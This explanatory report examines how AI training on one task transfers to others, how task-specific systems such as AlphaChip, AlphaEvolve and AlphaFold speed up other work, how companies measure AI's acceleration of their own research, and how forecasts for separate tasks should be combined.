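Models can also pick up general habits of work. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success rate on a benchmark of real software changes rose by 5.8 points, although none of the office tasks involved software. The trained model reread less material, and the share of its attempts that included a formal test nearly doubled. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of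 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks. However, the training began with supervised fine-tuning on another model's work, so the better habits may have come from that model and not from the office tasks. Ritchie and colleagues call their causal explanation a hypothesis.

Good habits can raise scores considerably when a model is already close to succeeding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports a third Surge AI experiment, in which Kimi K2.7 Code was trained on 1,700 programming tasks and tested on six other programming benchmarks. All six scores rose, by between 4.7 and 20 points. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature, and the trained model completed the feature more often. This transfer was between kinds of programming, which are much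 more alike than mathematics and law.

### When training on one task harms another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism that explains both gains and losses. In their mathematical model, a network first selects a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more likely. How much of this increase carries over to another problem depends on the overlap c, which measures how similarly the network represents the two problems. The simplest case has one training problem. If training multiplies the odds of using a successful strategy by k on that problem, it multiplies them by k^c on the other.

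Suppose a network can either search or simplify, and it searches with probability 0.2 on both problems, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training raises the probability on the first problem to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, so the odds rise by a factor k of 16. With an overlap of 0.5, the odds on the second problem rise by a factor of 4, the square root of 16, and the network now searches half the time. Its success rate on the second problem rises from 20 to 50 per cent if that problem requires searching, but falls from 80 to 50 per cent if it requires simplifying.

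Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Another language model sorted the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before mathematics training to 2.66 afterwards.

Training on harder problems can do more damage to performance on other tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on difficult ones. The second copy did better on a hard mathematics competition (21.7 per cent against 15.8) but worse on short programs (73.1 against 82.3).

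Developers can limit such losses by mixing different kinds of training data. In the same study, a model trained on all six domains generally matched or beat the models trained on a single domain, even though each domain contributed the same 3,000 examples. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics and then on programming. They stayed about as accurate in mathematics, but all became worse at predicting ordinary text. The decline was smaller in models whose mathematics training had included 0.5 to 5 per cent of broader data from an earlier stage.

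Most of this harm does not matter for a task-specific system. Users of a translation program, for example, will not notice if it loses the ability to write poetry.

### Jagged abilities

General-purpose models have jagged abilities partly because transfer is uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

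Models have improved greatly since then, but their performance is still uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents do the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Some of that gap may exist because the coding is harder for people too. The gap between software and physical work is wider still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2026 AI Index finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

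Benchmark scores can be highly correlated across models even when each model is jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. If every new model gained 10 points on both training-run checks and inference code, the two scores would correlate perfectly, but the 54-point gap between them would remain.

In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires, so they can't easily tell why the model fails. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task whose steps are known. A network was trained to predict the next board in a series. The correct prediction depended on a sum calculated from the current board and on information carried over from earlier boards. Training on prediction also taught the network to calculate the sums, but unevenly, and this unevenness explained part of its failures at prediction.

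The gaps also shift over time. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that AI's present abilities are a poor guide to which tasks it will master next, citing a 2016 table of important AI abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has much more data than a person and where the human brain has no especially efficient method. That would put scientific reasoning ahead of perception and movement. Forecasters who assume that AI will progress from its current strengths to the most similar tasks would get this order wrong.

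### Specialists and generalists

A specialist can still beat a generalist at its own task. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared a model trained on all six of their domains with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The specialist scored 47.5 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, against 34.9 for the generalist. It also scored higher on graduate-level science (55.7 against 50.6), which looks like transfer from mathematics. But it scored lower on programming (22.0 against 29.3) and on a logic puzzle (0.5 against 45.2). Different teams trained the two models on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialising.

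The leading companies' general models have quickly overtaken some specialised systems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, in ordinary language and within the time allowed to contestants. However, Google DeepMind had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of worked solutions.

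OpenAI saw the same thing in programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for generating thousands of candidate programs and choosing which to submit. This system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. OpenAI's later general model o3 scored 396 on the same problems without the hand-designed procedure, enough for a gold medal. The advantage from specialising was therefore smaller than the gain from the next general model, though the result doesn't show that generality itself helps, since o3 was also newer.

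Task-specific systems have lasted better where the data are not language. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a purpose-built machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The model takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid, calculates the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead. Training on textbooks probably helps little with that calculation. Biologists use purpose-built systems such as AlphaFold to predict protein structures. A general-purpose model can run specialized systems like these as tools.

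Small specialist models are also still used to train general ones. Yin and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that only judged whether an answer matched the correct one, as did Cheng, Hao and colleagues. A single training run in Yin and colleagues' experiment produced about 60,000 answers. A large general-purpose model could have marked them too, but at a higher cost per answer.

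### The cost of adding another task

In 2023 Matthew Barnett gave an example of how transfer could change the pace of automation. In it, automating any one task with a separate system costs $1 trillion. Developers can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | General model | General model, average per task |
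|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $101 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $11 billion |

For a single task, the two approaches cost the same. With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable task, then save up for the next, and automation would spread over decades. With a general model, companies would spend $999 billion without automating anything, then automate one task with each additional billion.

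The general model also makes it worthwhile to automate tasks that would never be worth building a separate system for. Suppose each task is worth $50 billion to automate. Nobody would pay $1 trillion to automate just one, but 21 are together worth $1.05 trillion, and a general model would automate them all for $1.02 trillion. Each further task would add $50 billion in value and cost $1 billion.

The experiments on transfer matter mostly for the $1 billion figure. If logic puzzles and tables need their own training data while programming improves with little extra training, adaptation will be much more expensive for some tasks than for others. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks cost $1 billion each to add and the other 50 cost $100 billion each, for a total of about $5 trillion. Half the tasks would still arrive almost at once, but the rest would follow more slowly.

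Barnett also accepts that generality comes in degrees. Barnett estimates that a model that can automate almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one that can automate a few valuable tasks. Developers would take time to move through that range, and models would become able to do more tasks along the way, so the arrival would be less abrupt than in the example.

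Barnett expects many AI systems to be specialised even when a general model is available, because general models cost more to run. A translator, for example, does not need the very broad abilities that a chief executive may need. A developer would therefore adapt a general model to translation, then compress it as far as possible while keeping the translations acceptable. Suppose the full model costs $1 to translate a contract and the compressed one costs 1 cent. If compression costs $1 million, it pays for itself after about a million contracts.

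The compressed translator would do only one task, but it and the specialists for law or accounting would all come from the same general model. When developers improved that model, they could adapt and compress it again for each task. If all AI had to be task-specific from the start, there would be no shared model to adapt, and in Barnett's example each new task would again cost $1 trillion.

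## Can a system that does one task speed up progress on others?

Task-specific systems already speed up other work, usually by doing one step of a longer job. For example, biologists have trained new systems on AlphaFold's predictions, and Google has used an AI system to lay out the chips it uses to train other AI. These are tool links, so the two systems don't need to share parameters. The benefit depends on how much of the later work the tool does and on what people would have used without it.

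### Laying out chips

Google's AlphaChip decides where to put components on a computer chip. One section of a chip can hold many large memory blocks and millions of smaller parts, and their positions determine the length of the wires between them. Longer wires make the chip slower and waste power. AlphaChip places the memory blocks one at a time, and a conventional program then places the small parts. Reinforcement learning trains AlphaChip to favour placements that lead to short wires and little crowding.

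Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, report that their system, since named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those of engineers, which could take months. Google has since used it for several generations of TPUs, the processors it uses to train and run its AI models. In 2024 Google DeepMind said that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of one TPU, with wires 3.2 per cent shorter than in the engineers' versions, and 25 blocks of a later TPU, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter.

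Other chip designers dispute that the method is better than existing software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it and found that a commercial program and an older technique based on random changes often produced better layouts. Markov (2024) criticized the original paper's methods and comparisons more broadly in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the 2023 test had skipped the practice on earlier chips that AlphaChip depends on and had used much less computing power. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. The journal *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum.

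Nobody disputes that Google used AlphaChip's layouts, and the chips built with them train Google's other AI systems. But if commercial software would have done equally well, AlphaChip has added almost nothing to those systems' progress. The published figures compare AlphaChip with engineers, and only on wire length. Google has not said how much faster the finished chips run, or how much sooner they were ready, as a result.

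General-purpose models now do similar work. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved the design of an AMD graphics processor by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The models reportedly fitted a year of development into less than five months. OpenAI has also used its models to improve circuits in Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI. The AMD processor is not yet on sale, so its effect on AI training is unknown.

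### Writing faster code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it, for example by timing it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and Gemini then suggests further changes to the best ones. The method works only where a computer can score the results.

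In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how Google has used the system. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in a neural network, which made one set of routines 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

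Judging by the two figures, the routines took up only about 5 per cent of the training run. A routine that is 23 per cent faster needs 1/1.23, or 81 per cent, of its former time, a saving of 19 per cent. Saving 19 per cent on 5 per cent of the run shortens the whole run by about 1 per cent.

Saving 1 per cent on a very expensive training run is worthwhile but does little to speed up AI progress. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes less than three days to grow by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve would need to find many such savings to speed up progress noticeably.

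AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and makes Gemini cheaper to train, which creates a feedback loop. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of feedback takes months. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly further savings become harder to find.

AlphaEvolve is only partly an example of task-specific AI, because a general-purpose model suggests the changes. Google DeepMind's earlier AlphaDev is a purer example, because it had no language model and learned by reinforcement learning to write very short programs in a processor's own instructions. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's routines made a widely used sorting library up to 70 per cent faster on short lists, but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. AlphaDev had improved only a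 small part of the work of sorting a long list.

### Predicting protein structures

AlphaFold has helped build at least one other task-specific system. Protein designers often start with a shape and need an amino acid sequence that will fold into it, which is AlphaFold's task in reverse. Programs for this had little training data because laboratories had worked out relatively few structures. Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, used AlphaFold to predict the structures of 12 million proteins, which made their training set almost a thousand times larger. Given the shapes of natural proteins that were not in its training data, their system correctly predicted 51 per cent of the amino acids, almost 10 percentage points more than earlier methods.

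AlphaFold also helps with experiments. To find a protein's structure by crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record the resulting pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information needed to calculate the structure, so researchers often begin with a guess based on a similar protein. AlphaFold can supply the guess when no similar structure is known. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) tested an automatic version of this procedure on data for 215 recently published structures. In 87 per cent of cases, the procedure put at least half of the reference atoms along the protein's backbone within 0.2 nanometres of their published positions. This result shows that the procedure usually works, but it doesn't measure how much time laboratories save.

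The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Clinical papers were also about twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold as to cite typical work in structural biology. Selection could explain some of this, since ambitious and well-funded laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for whether AlphaFold speeds up other research, because it measures later research rather than the accuracy of AlphaFold's predictions.

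Predicting protein structures could speed up one part of drug discovery. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, Lyu and colleagues (2024) used a program to search for molecules that might bind to two human proteins, then tested the most promising ones in the laboratory. Searches using AlphaFold's predicted structures found molecules that bound about as often as searches using structures determined by experiment. For proteins like these, a prediction could replace months of laboratory work. But suppose that finding the structure takes six months of a ten-year drug project. An instant, perfect prediction would then shorten the project by only 5 per cent, because the chemistry and clinical trials would take as long as before.

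### From one task to a whole project

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. If a tool makes a share p of a project's working time s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time needed to build a new AI system, and a tool makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 4 per cent of the original time and the other work still takes 60 per cent, so the project takes 64 per cent of the original time and is about 1.56 times faster. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 per cent of the original time and would be only about 1.67 times faster.

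A second tenfold improvement to the same tool would help much less than the first, because coding would by then account for only 0.04/0.64, or about 6 per cent, of the remaining time. It would reduce the total from 0.64 to 0.604, making the project 6 per cent faster.

Mistakes reduce the gain too. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time, and an agent attempts all of it and succeeds 46 per cent of the time. People spend a tenth of the original coding time explaining the work and checking the results, and they redo whatever the agent gets wrong. The coding then takes 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64 of its former time. The whole project takes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.856 of its former time, which makes it about 1.17 times faster.

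The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the project needs the same amount of each as before. If a team writes code while it waits for a long training run, faster coding may save no time. But when code takes less effort to write, researchers may write more of it and run experiments they would once have skipped, and the formula doesn't count the value of those experiments.

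Companies that measure progress by the amount of code they produce may overestimate it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If the other work originally took half of everyone's time, for instance, the limit is twice the original output. A much bigger rise would suggest that people are writing more code for each idea, and that the extra code is worth less.

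### AI research as a set of tasks

The most detailed measurements of how AI speeds up other work come from AI research. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used the same groups to sort the work its researchers give to coding agents. The agents' output grew in every group between January and August 2026, but OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that output.

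The agents are also succeeding more often, though they are still much better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they have learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, success rates would rise even without any improvement in the agents.

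These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't measure the agents' share of all research. If two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents made up a tenth of a company's research, and the agents succeeded at 46 per cent of them, those successes would make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the estimate weights each task by how long it takes people, and relies partly on ratings by Claude. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction,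 under human supervision. Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on part of it, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company has automated more.

Other figures measure activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a member of its research staff worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured only running time, so an agent that spends all day on a failed approach counts as much as one that solves the problem. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then.

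People at OpenAI value the agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

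Outside tests have found a similar gap between carrying out research and directing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials, in each of which agents worked on the central question of a different unpublished research paper and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research. Two papers are a very small sample, but Epoch AI reached the same verdict with a different test. Owen (2026) sums up that verdict as "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

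If agents take over the engineering first, people will spend more of their time on the decisions that remain. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks, and says computing power may also become a tighter limit. Likewise, in the project example, coding falls from 40 per cent of the time to 6 per cent, and other work takes up the rest.

### Measuring the next system

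Workers can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In an early-2025 experiment with experienced programmers, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (uncertainty range 2 to 39 per cent). METR (2026) thinks that newer tools probably do speed programmers up, but has found the effect hard to measure. Its follow-up experiment had problems with who took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

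METR later tried to measure the speed-up of a whole company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026 it examined internal data, interviewed staff and studied the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October.

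This is much closer to an end-to-end measurement than a success rate or a count of code, because it is based on how quickly the next models improve. But it is not a controlled experiment, since nobody can observe Anthropic over the same months without AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and models may be improving more slowly on work with less clearly defined goals.

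Researchers disagree about how much faster a company's staff would have to work to double its rate of AI progress. Anthropic claims that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses this claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that fivefold faster labour would be enough. It thinks a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold.

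These estimates are closer together than they look. None of them comes from Amdahl's formula, but the formula allows a rough comparison by showing what share of progress must depend on labour for each to be right.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Share that depends on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 63% |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 57% |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 51% |

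When labour accounts for slightly more than half of progress, a small change in its share greatly changes how much faster labour must become to double the pace of progress. If the share is below half, no speed-up in labour can double the pace, because waiting for chips and training runs takes up more than half of the time. No company has published a measurement of this share, so forecasters can't say how much sooner the next model will arrive, even if they know exactly how much faster coding has become.

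The evidence for tool links between task-specific systems is weaker. AlphaFold's predictions improved a protein-design program by almost 10 percentage points, and AlphaDev sped up sorting by 1.7 to 70 per cent, depending on the list. AlphaChip's net contribution might be close to zero. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving and the near-doubling at Anthropic both involve general-purpose models. Of these sources, only the study of Anthropic includes an attempt to trace the gains through to the next generation of AI.

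## How should forecasts for separate tasks be combined?

A forecaster who predicts each task separately must decide how the tasks are linked before predicting when AI will be able to do all of them. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of mastering each of ten tasks by 2035. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI masters all ten by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the tasks are linked so that AI masters either all of them or none, the chance is 80 per cent.

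### The arithmetic of linked tasks

The links between tasks don't change the expected number mastered, which is eight in both cases. But they matter a great deal for forecasts of the first and last tasks to be mastered. If ten tasks each have a 20 per cent chance, AI has an 89 per cent chance of mastering at least one when the tasks are independent, but only a 20 per cent chance when it must master either all of them or none.

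Independence also spreads out the dates. Suppose AI is equally likely to master a task at any moment, with an average wait of ten years. With ten independent tasks, the first takes one year on average and the last takes 29. With a hundred, the last takes 52 years. If AI instead masters all the tasks at the same time, the average wait is ten years however many there are.

Most real tasks fall between these extremes. A simple way to represent them is to give each task i a score

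Z_i = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) E_i

where M is luck that all the tasks share, E_i is luck specific to one task, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. M and every E_i are independent draws from a standard bell curve. AI masters a task in time if its score is above a threshold, which the forecaster sets to give the right probability for that task. The table shows two results. The last column is for a pair of tasks that each started with a 20 per cent chance, and gives the chance for the second once AI has mastered the first.

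| Correlation (ρ) | All ten tasks, at 80% each | Second task after a surprise on the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 65% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the chance of mastering all ten tasks is well below 80 per cent. It can also fall below 11 per cent if the tasks compete for the same chips or money, because success on one then makes success on another less likely.

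Requiring all ten tasks rather than at least nine matters much more when the tasks are independent. The chance of mastering all ten is then 11 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for at least nine. If the tasks are either all mastered or all missed, both chances are 80 per cent.

### What expert surveys show about links

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. Its *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the wording of the tasks. One was folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and the median researcher gave AI even odds of doing this within 5.5 years. For routinely thinking up and proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, the median was 50 years.

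Progress since then has nearly reversed that order. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes AI as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and reports that an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI has shown much less skill at thinking up important new theorems, which is a separate ability. Also in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil expected robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

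Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts after about six and a half years. Levermore counted ten tasks that AI had mastered by then, compared with the nine or so the researchers had expected. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.21. Zero is perfect, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. When Levermore randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

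A Brier score measures accuracy on each task separately, so it cannot show whether a forecaster was right about the links between tasks. The pattern of errors is more informative. The researchers gave at least even odds to eight of the tasks, and AI had mastered four of them. The other four were laundry and three computer games. AI had also mastered six tasks to which they gave less than even odds, five of which involved language or code. The errors therefore clustered by field, with language tasks mastered earlier than forecast and games and robotics later, as one would expect if tasks in the same field share methods and data. Each cluster contains few tasks, though, and judging whether AI has mastered a task is partly subjective. Levermore counted neither of the Atari tasks as achieved, while Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted an Atari milestone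 as achieved in 2020.

More recent forecasts also tend to be wrong in the same direction. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews predictions from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Forecasts for competitive programming and AI companies' revenue were also too low. Todd traces many of the errors to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Someone who treated the forecasts as independent would have underestimated the chance of so many failing together. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP, so underestimating AI's abilities need not mean underestimating its effect on the economy.

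In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked each researcher to predict when AI would reach three specific milestones and when it would reach human level. They found no statistically significant correlation between researchers' dates for the milestones and their dates for human-level AI.

This is weak evidence that the researchers saw no link. Each milestone had only about 36 forecasts, too few for a correlation below about 0.33 to be significant. A correlation across people also differs from a correlation between events. If every researcher gave the same dates, their answers would show no correlation, even if they all believed that early success on one task would bring the others forward. A survey could measure that belief by asking, for example, "If AI wrote a bestselling novel next year, when would you then expect human-level AI?"

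Changes between surveys are also ambiguous. In 2019 researchers gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, but their date for human-level AI barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. The 2019 survey defined human-level AI as AI that can do over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, an easier target than the "every task" of 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2023 the forecasts for many milestones moved much earlier and the date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

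On the forecasting site Metaculus, *How correlated will progress be across subfields of AI* (2021) drew only 18 forecasters, whose median answer for 2021 to 2025 was a weak correlation of 0.16. The question closed in January 2025, and Metaculus still listed it as awaiting resolution that August. Even a resolved figure could not be used directly in the table above, because it would measure how progress in different fields varies together, whereas ρ describes luck in meeting a deadline.

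### Every task and every occupation

Forecasts for tasks and occupations in AI Impacts' surveys appear inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, but the date for occupations is 69 years later. In the 2022 survey the gap was wider, with dates of 2060 and 2164.

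*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's definition concerns whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them. For the question about tasks, AI Impacts told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents may still have had adoption in mind when answering the question about occupations.

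Different participants answered the two questions in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the gap could appear without any individual being inconsistent. One possible explanation, which the survey doesn't test, is that "every task" made people imagine a single, generally capable machine, while "every occupation" made them think of a long list of jobs and of the one that would be automated last. The first group would then be treating progress on different tasks as linked, and the second would be treating it as largely independent.

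The exact years also depend on how researchers ask the question and process the answers. In 2016, people asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task gave a median of 40 years away. Others were asked for the chance within 40 years and gave a median of only 30 per cent. Analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

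A panel gave an earlier date for a narrower target. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050. Leaving out physical work removes many of the tasks that seem least linked to progress in language models.

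### From mathematics to other tasks

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently used progress on one task to forecast progress on all the others. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is that AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than most people expected. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026.

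Patel's inference has two steps. The first goes from mathematics to AI research and depends on a common cause: the same training methods work wherever a computer can check the results. In AI research, for example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Patel also thinks much of AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

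The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses another objection, from Cindy Wu, that most of the difficulty lies in defining a good measure of progress. Patel suggests several measures that don't depend on a particular method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These measures are reasonable, but AI research still differs from mathematics in that a computer can often check a formal proof quickly, whereas testing a new training method may take a long and expensive run. Success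 in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about how well AI will do at research that depends on such runs.

The second step goes from AI research to everything else, and it requires tool links. AI that is good at research must produce learning methods that improve AI at other work. Patel's best example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors built it for translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Patel acknowledges that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job. The argument requires only that better AI research will eventually produce a system that can edit video, not that skill in mathematics will transfer directly to video editing.

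Patel also cites a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This supports the second step for tasks where text is enough, but gives it much less support for tasks that need new laboratory measurements or records of how people do a job.

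Erdil doubts that the second step will happen quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion from 27 November, Erdil questions whether AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data could keep speeding up progress for long. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

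People can watch the same progress in mathematics and still disagree about the combined forecast. A forecaster might give the first step a 50 per cent chance, and the second a 40 per cent chance if the first succeeds, which makes the chance of both 20 per cent. If new results in mathematics raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the chance of both rises to 36 per cent. More proofs by AI can't raise it above 40 per cent without evidence about the second step.

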